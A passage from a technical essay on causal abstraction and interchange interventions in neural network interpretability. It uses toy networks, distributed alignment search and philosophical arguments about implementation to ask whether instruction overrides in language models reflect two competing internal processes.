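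Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, work through a small example with four binary inputs. In their high-level model, $E_1$ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, $E_2$ is 1 if the last two are equal, and the output is 1 if $E_1 = E_2$. (These letters differ from the paper's to avoid confusion with network B.) The network has two hidden layers of four units each. In the first hidden layer, one unit computes $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and another computes $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. Both units are 0 if the two inputs are equal, and exactly one is 1 if the inputs differ. So the function for $E_1$ only needs to check whether these two units have the same value. The other two units in that layer give $E_2$ in the same way, and the whole second hidden layer goes into the leftover group.

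Geiger and colleagues showed in *Causal Abstraction* that any such matching combines three simplifications: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. The example uses all three. It ignores the second hidden layer, merges units in pairs, and keeps only whether the members of a pair are equal.

Because researchers may ignore variables, a network can have several correct abstractions. For example, ignoring $h$ and $i$ in network A turns the two-process model into the one-function description, which is also correct but weaker.

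### Re-describing the activations first

In network B, constructive abstraction can match $h$ to $u$ and $i$ to $v$, or the reverse. Neither matching works, because only $v$ affects the output and it carries both influences. The combinations $(u+v)/2$ and $(u-v)/2$ would work, but each uses both units, and constructive abstraction does not allow the groups of units matched to $h$ and $i$ to overlap.

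In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to such cases. The researcher first applies an *alignment map*, an invertible function that re-describes the activations as new variables, and then sorts those variables into groups. Because the function is invertible, each pair $(u, v)$ corresponds to exactly one pair $(h, i)$, and the re-description loses no information. Network B rewritten in terms of $h$ and $i$ has the same equations as network A.

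The circuit with $E_1$ and $E_2$ can also be disguised. Suppose a network holds $E_1$ in one variable and the final answer in another, and copies the answer to the output. Like $u$, the variable holding $E_1$ then has no effect on the output. But $E_2$ is 1 exactly when the two variables are equal, so an invertible map on them recovers the original circuit.

Intervening on a re-described variable is more complicated than setting a unit's value. To set $h$ to 0 in network B while keeping $i$, the experimenter has to subtract the current value of $h$ from both $u$ and $v$, so the new activations depend on the old ones. Geiger and colleagues count such an operation as an intervention on a variable only if it has two properties of ordinary interventions. Interventions on different variables must give the same result in either order, and a later intervention on a variable must override an earlier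 one on the same variable. Setting one digit of a number has both properties. Someone can change 47 to 92 by setting either digit first, and setting the tens digit again replaces the earlier choice. Flipping a bit lacks the second property, because a second flip restores the original value.

Setting $h$ and $i$ in network B satisfies both requirements, but so does intervening on the variables of any other invertible re-description. If the map is unrestricted, researchers can match almost any algorithm to almost any network.

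### Swapping a value between two runs

The equation covers far more interventions than anyone could try, and many of them have no clear meaning. If an experimenter sets a unit to 7.3 and no input produces that value, the high-level model may have no corresponding state. Geiger, Lu and colleagues recommended using only values that the network itself produces. In an *interchange intervention*, the experimenter runs the network on one input, the *source*, and records an internal variable. They then run it on another input, the *base*, with that variable fixed at its recorded value. They make the same swap in the high-level model, using the same two inputs, and compare the outputs.

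Take the override, $(1,1)$, as the base and $(0,0)$ as the source. In the high-level model, the base has $h = 3$ and $i = 2$, and the source has $h = 0$. Swapping in the source's $h$ gives $d = 0 - 2 = -2$. So if the two-process model is right, removing the proverb's influence should leave "heavy" ahead by 2.

In network A, the experimenter replaces the 3 in unit $h$ with a 0, and the output is $-2$ as predicted.

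In network B, the units are $u = 5$ and $v = 1$ on the base and both 0 on the source. Swapping $u$ leaves $d = 1$, because $u$ doesn't affect the output, and swapping $v$ gives $d = 0$. Both outputs are wrong. If the experimenter instead computes $h = (u+v)/2 = 3$ and $i = (u-v)/2 = 2$, replaces $h$ with its source value of 0 and converts back, the units become $u = 0 + 2 = 2$ and $v = 0 - 2 = -2$. The output is then $-2$, which is correct. Network B therefore passes the test only when the experimenter re-describes its units as $h$ and $i$.

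In network C, no group of single units works. On the source input, only the unit for $(0,0)$ is active, and its output weight is 0. A swap that includes the unit for $(1,1)$ therefore gives $d = 0$, and any other swap leaves $d = 1$.

Swapping is a stricter test than probing. The unit $u$ has a different value on each of the four inputs, so a probe could recover both $h$ and $i$ from it perfectly, even though swapping $u$ never changes the output.

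*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the measure equals ordinary task accuracy. For a small task, researchers can try every combination. Geiger and colleagues describe a task with 81 possible inputs, which allows $81^2 = 6{,}561$ swaps of a single variable and $81^3 = 531{,}441$ swaps in which two variables take their values from different sources.

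The score compares only outputs, so Méloux and colleagues slightly overstate what it shows when they write that a perfect score for all variables means that every possible intervention has the same effect at both levels. Suppose the high-level model includes an idle variable, one that affects nothing. If we match it to $u$, every swap will succeed, even if nothing in the network computes the idle variable. A perfect score is therefore informative only about high-level variables that affect the output.

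### Pairs that separate one variable from two

Some choices of base and source would make even a wrong hypothesis succeed. Suppose an experimenter believes that some location in a network carries $h$. The location might instead hold the whole answer, as $v$ does in network B, in which case a swap gives the $d$ of the source. Or it might have no effect, like $u$, in which case the swap leaves the $d$ of the base. The table compares these predictions.

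| Base $(c,r)$ | Source $(c,r)$ | Location carries $h$ | Location holds the whole answer | Location has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | (0,0) | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| (0,0) | (1,1) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,0) | (0,1) | 0 | −2 | 3 |
| (0,1) | (1,0) | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| (1,1) | (0,1) | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| (1,1) | (1,0) | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In the first four rows, the base and source differ in both the cue and the instruction, and the three predictions are all different. When the two prompts have the same instruction, as in the fifth row, swapping a location that carries $h$ gives the same result as swapping one that holds the whole answer, because $h_{\text{source}} - i_{\text{base}}$ equals $h_{\text{source}} - i_{\text{source}}$. When the prompts have the same cue, as in the last row, swapping $h$ should change nothing, so an idle location also passes the test.

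Across all 16 combinations of base and source, $u$ and $v$ each give the predicted output for $h$ half the time. An experimenter who used only pairs with the same instruction would score $v$ at 100% and conclude that it carried the habit alone.

The same reasoning applies to $i$, with the cue and the instruction exchanged. A common design compares a prompt with and without an instruction. The cue is the same in both versions, so swapping $i$ and swapping the whole answer have the same predicted effect. Rana's patches used this design, which is another reason they couldn't show how many processes were involved.

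To test whether influences add up, it is much better to compare the size of the logit difference than the winning answer, which is all that many studies record. With base $(0,0)$ and source $(1,1)$, the two-process model predicts a lead of 3 for "fonder" and the whole-answer hypothesis predicts a lead of 1, so the predicted winner is the same. The two hypotheses also predict the same winner with base $(0,1)$ and source $(1,0)$. In the other two informative rows, one hypothesis predicts a tie and the other predicts a winner.

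### Learning a rotation

The right re-description of network B is easy to see, but nobody could guess the right one for a layer with hundreds of units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents *distributed alignment search*, which finds a re-description by training.

They introduce it with a tiny network that computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$". Its hidden units are the inputs turned through 20°:

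$$H_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad H_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

The network outputs "true" if $H_1 + H_2 > 1.8$, which gives the right answer on all four inputs. An experimenter might align $H_1$ with $x_1$ and replace its value on the base input $(0,1)$ with its value on the source input $(1,1)$. Both inputs of the high-level model are then true, so its output is "true". In the network, $H_1$ becomes about 0.60 and $H_2$ stays at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the output is "false". If the experimenter rotates the hidden layer back by 20° before the swap and forward again afterwards, the two inputs occupy separate coordinates and every swap succeeds. The first swap failed because of the choice of axes, which was arbitrary.

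In general, let $n_b$ and $n_s$ be the activations of a layer on the base and the source, and let $R$ be a rotation. The swap replaces $n_b$ with

$$n' = R^{-1}\big(P_0 R\, n_b + P_1 R\, n_s\big)$$

where $P_1$ keeps the rotated coordinates assigned to the high-level variable and $P_0$ keeps the others. The researcher chooses the layer and the number of coordinates, freezes the network, and starts from some initial $R$. For many pairs of inputs, a computer then compares the network's output after the swap with the high-level model's output after the same swap, and adjusts $R$ by gradient descent to reduce the difference. For network B, a 45° rotation would do, since $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ is just $h$ multiplied by $\sqrt2$. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, later made the number of coordinates part of what is learned, which removes a search by hand, and used the method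 on the language model Alpaca.

Méloux and colleagues call this a "what-then-where" strategy, because the researcher first chooses an algorithm and then looks for it in the network. The rotation is trained on answers from the high-level model, so a high score comes partly from the search itself. The score is stronger evidence for the chosen algorithm when the same search gives rival algorithms lower scores.

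### The hierarchical equality experiment

Geiger, Wu and colleagues made that comparison on a task from psychology. Each input consists of four objects, $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and the correct answer is the truth value of $(w = x) = (y = z)$. The answer is true for (A, A, B, B), where both pairs match, and for (A, B, C, D), where neither does. It is false for (A, B, C, C), where only the second pair matches. Each object was a random vector. A network with three hidden layers learned to do the task without errors, even on vectors it had not seen in training.

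The high-level model has two intermediate variables, one for whether $w = x$ and one for whether $y = z$, and it outputs whether they agree. This resembles the two-process hypothesis in that each variable depends on its own part of the input and the two are combined only at the output. Of the two rival models, one computes only whether $w = x$ and leaves the rest to the final step, and the other stores only the identity of $w$.

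For the model with both relations, the learned rotation reached an accuracy of 1.00 in the first hidden layer of a network with 16 units per layer, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With 32 units per layer, the best result was 0.99. A search over groups of neighbouring neurons reached only 0.60, while converting the learned rotation into the nearest matching of single neurons gave 0.73. Since the converted matching scored higher, the neuron search can't have been exhaustive. The researchers estimated that a full search would have taken about 19 years. So these scores don't prove that no grouping of neurons would work. But the learned rotation turned most of the axes, which suggests that each relation was spread over many neurons and that each neuron helped to carry both. Swapping a group of neurons would then move parts of both relations at once, much as swapping $v$ moves both $h$ and $i$.

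The rival model that stored only the identity of $w$ scored near 0.50 in every layer. The rival with only the first relation scored 0.90 in the first layer with 16 units and 0.99 with 32. This doesn't count against the model with two relations, because ignoring one variable of a correct model leaves another correct model. In the second layer, the score for both relations fell to between 0.51 and 0.67, so a variable that is easy to find in one layer can be largely gone by the next.

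As a check, Geiger and colleagues ran the search on networks with random weights, which answered at chance. In small networks, the search did no better than chance, and they take this as evidence that the method can't build new behaviour out of random structure. But the score rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input, which shows that a swap can sometimes succeed through pathways unrelated to how the network normally works.

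Their second experiment shows another way a perfect score can mislead. BERT, an early transformer, had learned to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs from it by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car". Adding a negation reverses the relation, so "not playing sitars" does not imply "not playing instruments". The high-level model has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and one for whether the word in the first sentence implies its replacement in the second. In layer 9, a rotation matched this model with an accuracy of 1.00.

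The researchers then kept that rotation fixed and learned a second one within the part that seemed to represent the relation between the words. That part split almost perfectly, with accuracies of 0.97 to 0.98, into smaller parts that represented the individual words. So at that layer the network had stored "taxi" and "car" as individual words, and nothing shows that it had already computed whether one implies the other. In the equality network, the same procedure failed to find the identity of $w$ inside the variable for $w = x$ (0.51), so that network had computed the relation.

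This matters for any claim that a process has its own intermediate variable. A part of the residual stream could be mistaken for the "pull towards 'fonder'" just because it contains the words "Absence makes the heart grow". Swapping those words for others would remove the pull even if the network computed it only in a later layer, perhaps together with the instruction.

### Approximate abstraction

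Networks trained on realistic tasks rarely match a simple algorithm on every swap. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) therefore measured the distance between the two levels as the largest difference over the allowed interventions. Geiger and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction* lets researchers choose the similarity measure, the probability of each intervention, and a statistic such as the average. One set of choices gives interchange intervention accuracy, which scores each swap as 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't, then averages the scores.

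These measures can give quite different impressions. If someone matches $v$ in network B to $h$, the predicted $d$ is exactly right for half of the 16 pairs and wrong by 2 for the rest. The average error is 1, the largest is 2 and the accuracy is 50%. To correct the hypothesis, an experimenter would need to know that the failures are exactly the pairs in which the instruction differs, and none of these figures shows that.

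If 70% of swaps succeed, the algorithm might be mostly right or a completely misleading account of the network. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) raise this problem in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* and suggest that a network may be best described by different algorithms on different inputs.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer transformer, to add three numbers $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ between 1 and 10, and it learned to answer all 1,000 possible inputs correctly. They then tested several high-level models, each with one intermediate variable, which could be a single number, the sum of two of them, or the full total. If the variable is $X + Y$, for example, swapping its value from source $4 + 5 + 6$ into base $1 + 2 + 3$ should give $9 + 3 = 12$.

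In layers 1 to 4, swaps of single numbers succeeded with high accuracy, so the model had not yet added anything. By layer 11, only swaps of the total succeeded. In between, swaps of partial sums were partly accurate, and $X + Y$ was more accurate than $Y + Z$ or $X + Z$. The researchers think this is because a transformer has access to $X$ but not $Z$ when it processes $Y$. Swaps of the total had perfect accuracy in every layer, including the early ones where the model had not computed it, because swapping everything a layer holds about the input also swaps the answer. The researchers call this whole-answer hypothesis, listed in the table above, the *trivial model* because it fits any layer and explains nothing.

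A *combined causal model* divides the possible inputs into sets and assigns each set its own algorithm. For instance, it might add $X$ and $Y$ first when $X$ is at most 3, add $Y$ and $Z$ first when $X$ is between 4 and 6, and use the trivial model for the rest. For each input, the model switches off the variables of the other algorithms. Pîslar and colleagues call the share of inputs that get a non-trivial algorithm the *strength* of the hypothesis, and measure its *faithfulness* by interchange intervention accuracy. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness and zero strength.

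To find the sets, they tested each algorithm on pairs of inputs, using each member of a pair once as the base and once as the source. They then gathered as many inputs as possible for one algorithm while keeping its accuracy above a chosen threshold, and repeated this with the remaining inputs. For addition, they did this in layer 7. Combined models covered more inputs than single ones when the required accuracy was between 0.9 and 1.0, but not at 0.8.

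The second task had 64 inputs, each a logical formula such as "not ((not true) and false)". In layer 10, no single algorithm from one group covered more than 50% of the inputs at perfect accuracy, but a combination covered 75%. Under that combination, for some inputs the network still held the first truth value, or the operator in front of it, separately, and for others it had already applied the operator. Another combination covered 88%, although each of its members covered less than 50%. At an accuracy of 0.8, the difference again disappeared because even single algorithms covered all the inputs.

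Some of this improvement was guaranteed because the procedure begins with the algorithm that covers the most inputs and only adds to it, so a combination can't cover fewer inputs than its best member. The procedure also used the same swaps to form the sets and to score them. Each accuracy covers only swaps between inputs in the same set, not swaps with a base from one set and a source from another. Still, the size of the gains suggests that the network was at different stages for different inputs in the same layer, which an average over all inputs would hide.

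Instruction overrides may well have this structure. The model $d = h - i$, where $i$ is positive whenever there is an instruction, could fit the failures in which Rana's prohibitions lowered the probability of the forbidden word, but not those in which they raised it. A researcher could always find some prompts that fit by running the swaps first and keeping the successes. The two-process claim would be much stronger if the researcher named the prompts it covers before running swaps between prompts that differ in both the cue and the instruction.

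## Which mappings between network and algorithm to allow

Whether an interchange intervention succeeds depends on the alignment map between the network and the algorithm. Network B fits the two-process model only after re-description, so a researcher who forbids re-description will find no separate processes there. But permitting every invertible function may let a researcher find any processes they choose. Philosophers of mind encountered this problem decades before anyone tested neural networks this way.

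### Rocks, walls and input memories

In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state machine that takes no input. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument, which applies even to a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock is never in the same physical state twice, so we can call its states in those seven minutes $s_1$ to $s_7$. Now take an abstract machine that alternates between two states, A and B. If "A" means "$s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$" and "B" means "$s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$", the rock goes through ABABABA just as the machine does. The same method works for any other machine of this kind. Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, similarly claimed that some pattern of moving molecules in the wall behind him has the same structure as the word processor Wordstar, so the wall is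 running Wordstar on the textbook definition of computation.

If mappings like these were enough, a rock would contain two processes as surely as network A does.

Chalmers replies that Putnam's mapping covers only what happened on one occasion, while a machine's rules also cover what would happen in other circumstances. The rock might have passed through quite different states if the air had been colder, and the mapping leaves out any state that the machine could have entered but didn't. Searle accepted that a stricter definition that mentions causal relations between states could probably rule out the claim that walls run Wordstar. He still held that observers assign computational states to physical systems rather than discover them there. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, answer that an observer may choose to call a voltage "1" but doesn't decide whether that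 voltage opens a gate.

Causal rules alone, however, are easy to satisfy. Chalmers considers a system with an "input memory", a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. Such a system implements every simple automaton that has the same outputs. Because the memory records all the inputs so far, we can match each of its states to the state the automaton should have reached. For example, suppose one device always outputs 0, and another works out whether each number it receives is prime but outputs 0 either way. If we add an input memory and a dial to the first device, it implements the second, although nothing in it checks for primes.

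Chalmers's remedy was the *combinatorial state automaton*, in which each state is a list of values. A physical system implements it only if each value has its own region of the system, and these regions can vary independently and affect one another as the rules specify. Very few systems meet this condition for a complex automaton. Constructive abstraction requires much the same of a network. Alignment maps relax this requirement, which again makes it too easy for a network to count as implementing an algorithm.

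### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any invertible function on each layer, every algorithm is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
2. No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
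3. For every possible answer, each layer has some activations that would make the network give that answer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct answer to every input.

They also showed that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second condition, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail for models with very large vocabularies, but it seems to hold well in practice.

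Network B is small enough to show how the proof works. Suppose somebody claims that B first checks whether the cue and the instruction agree, setting $E = 1$ if $c = r$ and $E = 0$ otherwise. A final step then works out $c$ from $E$ and $r$ and gives the usual four values of $d$. This algorithm has the right outputs, but no part of B compares the cue with the instruction.

Number the inputs (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) from 1 to 4, and re-describe the layer with two new variables, $p$ and $q$. In a normal run, both equal the number of the input. Let $p$ stand for $E$, which is 1 when $p$ is 1 or 4, and let $q$ be left over. An interchange intervention takes $p$ from the source and $q$ from the base. If the two inputs differ, this produces a combination such as $p = 2$, $q = 4$, which never occurs in a normal run. Whoever designs the map is therefore free to decide which activations it stands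 for. Let them be

$$u = 10p + q, \qquad v = \text{the value of } d \text{ that the agreement algorithm predicts}$$

With base (1,1) and source (1,0), the source has $E = 0$ and the base has $r = 1$, so the algorithm predicts $d = -2$. The map turns this combination into $u = 24$ and $v = -2$, and B outputs $-2$. All twelve mixed combinations get different values of $u$, none of which occurs in a normal run. The map is therefore invertible on these points, and the designer can extend it to all other points. The interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

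The general proof repeats this layer by layer. Each new variable encodes everything that has happened so far, and the map sends every unnatural combination to activations that produce the required answer. There are always enough activations, because uncountably many lead to each answer and the swaps produce only countably many combinations. The second condition plays the same role as Chalmers's input memory. The algorithm's answers come from the map, whose designer looked up each one and wrote it into $v$.

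The same construction would work for an algorithm with one intermediate variable or, if the layer is wide enough, with twenty. So when the maps are unrestricted, we can't learn anything from a perfect score about how many processes a network contains.

### Perfect scores for untrained networks

A proof that such maps exist doesn't show that anyone would find one in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity. The simplest matched variables to single units, and the next were linear maps like the rotations of distributed alignment search. The most complex were *reversible networks*, neural networks whose every step can be undone exactly.

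One experiment used a network trained to over 99% accuracy on the hierarchical equality task, which involves an equality relation within each of two pairs of objects. Linear maps found both relations easily in the early layers but much less well in the third. When a ten-layer reversible network served as the map, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer. The linear result therefore suggests that the two variables have merged by the third layer, while the non-linear result suggests that they are still separate. The most complex maps also reached more than 80% accuracy on the first layer of a network with random weights, which can't do the task.

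The one exception was the algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object, which stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues think their reversible networks were too small for it, because the object's identity still seemed to be present in the activations. Geiger and colleagues cite the difficulty of learning these maps as a sign that the maps are contrived. This argument is fair for this algorithm, but the other two were not hard to match.

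The other experiment tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on *indirect object identification*. In this task, a model reads about two people, say Juana and Kristi, who find a mango. If the text then says that Kristi gave it to someone, the model should supply "Juana". The high-level model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, yet non-linear maps applied to the middle layer reached 100% accuracy on models of every size before any training. For the two smallest models, the maps' accuracy was lower after training than before it.

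Simpler maps became accurate as training progressed. The largest model began to solve the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map was almost perfect from the start of training, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. Linear maps came close only at the end, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify trusting linear maps over the others, though this pattern inclines them to do so. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself did.

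A model can score 100% on the usual measure of abstraction without meeting the definition, which is why these results seem to conflict with the theorem's fifth condition. The untrained models and the two smallest trained ones don't solve the task, and Sutter and colleagues themselves accept that an algorithm can't be an abstraction of a network that fails the algorithm's task. If the base and the source are the same sentence, a swap changes nothing, whatever the map, so a model that gets the sentence wrong will still get it wrong. The map can steer the network to the right answer only when the swap mixes two different inputs. A failing model can therefore score 100% only if the test never swaps a sentence that it gets wrong with itself.

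Researchers can close this gap by also counting runs without swaps. That would exclude untrained networks, but it wouldn't help with instruction overrides, where the high-level model is supposed to reproduce the network's actual output, even when that is "fonder" and the prompt asked for "heavy". Any hypothesis worth testing already fits the outputs, so the fifth condition holds and the theorem applies.

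A more useful check was to train the map on one set of names and score it on a different set. The map then performed poorly, although it had worked on new sentences with familiar names. It had apparently learned something about those names rather than a general way to read their order.

### Several accounts of one small network

Stricter maps don't guarantee a single interpretation either. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of interpretations of the XOR network they trained when they first looked for working sub-networks and then interpreted them. They also tried starting from two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second. For each algorithm, they went through the possible groups of neurons and kept the placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. After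 they removed placements contained in a more general one, 159 remained, with at least one for each algorithm.

The mappings here used only groups of single neurons, so complicated re-descriptions can't be the reason that so many explanations fit. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of sub-network readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one sub-network reading. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline was no longer clear after four gates. A language model has to do far more than that, which may reduce the number of explanations that fit, but nobody can extrapolate safely from networks this small. A larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 working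 circuits in its last few layers.

Many of these accounts place the same algorithm in different neurons, which doesn't affect the count. The two XOR algorithms both have two intermediate variables, but the variables themselves are different. That difference is what matters for the claim that a habit opposes an instruction.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if all of them help people to predict and control the network. Physicists accept something similar, since Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics posit different things and make the same predictions. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that even theories designed to stop everything from computing everything allow one system to implement several complex automata at once. Having several acceptable explanations is harder to accept when the claim is that a conflict literally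 exists. If a habit and an instruction appear in one good account of a network and not in another equally good one, it isn't clear why the first should determine whether the conflict exists. Choosing the simplest account might help, but in these experiments simplicity never narrowed the choice to one. The claim would be much more secure if every acceptable account contained both processes.

### Restricting maps to linear functions

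The most common response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. There is some reason to expect linear maps to find the information a network uses, because a later layer can easily read information that a weighted sum recovers. Geiger and colleagues list studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and other tasks that assume linear maps, and they knew of no causal variable in a pretrained language model that needs a non-linear one. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence store it non-linearly. A vector's direction gives the symbol and its length gives the symbol's position, so vectors for the same symbol in different positions can lie on one line. A rule that allows only linear maps would miss those variables.

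Allowing only linear maps does exclude the agreement algorithm for the three toy networks, because $d$ is a weighted sum of the units in each. Replacing one source with another in a linear swap must therefore change $d$ by the same amount for every base. Under the agreement algorithm, however, changing $E$ from 0 to 1 lowers $d$ by 3 without the instruction and raises it by 3 with the instruction.

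The restriction can't separate network A from the lookup table, though. In network C, call the four units $n_{00}$, $n_{10}$, $n_{01}$ and $n_{11}$ after the inputs they stand for. Both supposed processes are weighted sums of them:

$$h = 3(n_{10} + n_{11}), \qquad i = 2(n_{01} + n_{11}), \qquad d = h - i$$

Adding $n_{11}$ and the total of all four units as two further variables makes the map invertible. Every swap of $h$ or $i$ then gives the predicted output, so C passes as a two-process network with a score of 100%.

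But swapping $h$ can give C intermediate activations that no input produces. With base (1,1) and source (0,0), the swap leaves $n_{00}$ and $n_{11}$ at 1 and $n_{10}$ at $-1$, although these units can't be negative in a normal run. In A and B, swapping $h$ always gives the activations of a real input, the one with the source's cue and the base's instruction. No linear map achieves this for every swap in C. The table shows which networks fit the two-process model under different rules.

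| Maps allowed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of single units | fits | does not fit | does not fit |
| Linear maps | fits | fits | fits |
| Linear maps whose swaps always give activations that some input produces | fits | fits | does not fit |
| All invertible maps | fits, and so does the agreement algorithm | fits, and so does the agreement algorithm | fits, and so does the agreement algorithm |

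The number of processes in B and C depends on the rule, and only A has two under every rule. The third rule agrees best with the earlier alteration tests, in which the two effects shared every weight in C but not in A or B. In a real model this rule may be too strict, because a swap between two long prompts will rarely reproduce the exact activations of a third prompt. Linear maps can also fail without lookup tables, when a swap acts through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

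### Variables that can be wrong

Another reply is to require more than the right causal pattern. Jacqueline Harding, one of the philosophers who wrote with Geiger, proposed in 2023 that part of a system represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the part can *misrepresent* the property. For example, a part that represents whether two faces have the same expression should be able to take the value for "same" when the faces differ, and so lead the system to a wrong answer.

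The requirement of use excludes $u$ in network B because $u$ has no effect on the output. It doesn't exclude the contrived variable $p$. It carries information about whether the cue and the instruction agree, and changing it changes the output as the agreement algorithm predicts. If an experimenter sets $p$ to its value from an input where the cue and the instruction disagree, B responds as though they disagreed even when they agree. So $p$ meets all three conditions. We could require the next layer to respond to the variable without help from the map, but that brings back the question of which maps to allow.

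Geiger and colleagues discuss a further complication with misrepresentation. Suppose a network compares faces correctly except for one pair of different faces, which it treats as the same. We would naturally call this a mistake, but an algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the network's answer is correct. To call the case an error, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly worse. Geiger and colleagues suggest we might do so because the simpler algorithm may predict better, or because the larger system may treat the case as an error and tend to correct it.

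Even so, asking what could be wrong inside the network helps in understanding instruction overrides. In the two-process model, an override can happen with both variables correct, when $h = 3$ and $i = 2$ and the habit outweighs the instruction. It can also happen because the network misses the instruction, so that $i$ is 0 although $r$ is 1. The network outputs "fonder" in both cases, but in the second the habit has no instruction signal to outweigh. A researcher who counts two processes should therefore be able to say whether either variable had the wrong value in a particular failure.

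### Prediction on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They are inclined to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever *some* alignment map makes the interventions match, because such a map gives people real control over the network. But they think a claim of this kind can be true and still explain little. A good explanation should also predict what the network does with inputs nobody has tried, and preferably what it will do after further training.

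They imagine a child who can tell whether two shapes are related in the same way as two faces. If the child really compares the two relations, they should also succeed with shapes and arrows, as long as they can tell "up" from "down". If the child fails, the original test didn't measure the general ability. They also cite a study of language models by Huang and colleagues, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models behaved on altered versions of a task. For example, a question about whether a price lies between two numbers might be altered by changing the currency.

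This standard succeeds in the toy case where linear maps failed. Suppose the cue can be twice as strong, $c = 2$, and the instruction is present. The two-process model predicts $d = 6 - 2 = 4$, and both A and B output 4. C's output depends on its other units, which we have not yet specified. Let the units for the inputs (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) compute $\max(0, 1-c-r)$, $\max(0, c-r)$ and $\max(0, r-c)$, respectively. These rules reproduce the original table, so the two-process model still fits C perfectly on the original four inputs, but with the stronger cue C outputs 5 instead of the predicted 4. The contrived map for B also fails this standard, because it was built for the combinations of those four inputs and gives no basis for predicting what happens on a new one.

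A narrow range of inputs can also make an explanation wrong about the inputs it does cover. For example, a network might ignore the instruction and have one unit that copies the cue and an output that copies the unit. If every prompt in the experiment contains either both the cue and the instruction or neither, then $c$ and $r$ are always equal. A high-level model in which the *instruction* sets the unit will then pass every test, but it will fail on a prompt that contains only the cue.

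One response is to attach a condition to the model, "valid only when $c = r$". The predictions are then correct, but the cause specified in the model is still wrong. Testing more inputs cannot completely remove the difficulty, because another network could behave identically on every tested input and differently on the next. Still, some ranges of inputs are clearly too narrow. Every Memo Trap prompt contains both a familiar opening and a contrary instruction, so an experimenter cannot tell from those prompts alone which of the two a variable depends on. The experimenter also needs prompts that contain only one of them.

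Further training provides a test that doesn't require swaps. Suppose someone trains each toy network to weaken the habit, using only prompts without an instruction, until the lead of "fonder" on those prompts falls from 3 to 1. In A, this reduces the weight from the cue, so the override also disappears and "heavy" leads by 1 when the instruction is present. In C, training changes only what the unit for (1,0) contributes, so "fonder" still leads by 1 when the instruction is present. If the habit is one process active in both situations, weakening it in one should weaken it in the other by about the same amount. Researchers could try this on a language model by training it on incomplete proverbs and measuring the logits on Memo Trap. A similar drop in both places would be some evidence for a shared habit, though training a large model can change much else.

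Network B gives the same outputs as A after this training. But training changes only $v$, because $u$ doesn't affect the output, so the old combination $(u-v)/2$ no longer represents the instruction alone. If the experimenter uses the old map to remove the habit from the override, $d$ becomes $-3$, although the weakened two-process model predicts $-2$. B still has two processes after training if the model only has to predict the outputs, but only A does if the variables found before training must also keep their roles.

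## Interventions that succeed through unrelated pathways

Allowing only linear maps rules out the contrived constructions that fit any algorithm to any network. But network C, the lookup table, still passes as a two-process network for the wrong reason.

When an experimenter removes the proverb's influence from the override, the swap puts C's units in a state that no input produces, yet the output is the one that the two-process model predicts:

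$$(n_{00},\, n_{10},\, n_{01},\, n_{11}) = (1,\,-1,\,0,\,1), \qquad d = 3(-1) + 1 = -2$$

In a normal override, the unit for $(1,1)$ supplies the whole output of 1. After the swap it still supplies 1, but the unit for a cue without an instruction, which is normally inactive on this prompt, adds $-3$. The swap therefore changed the output through a connection that the override doesn't use, not by removing a habit that was active in the override.

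### Inert and dormant directions

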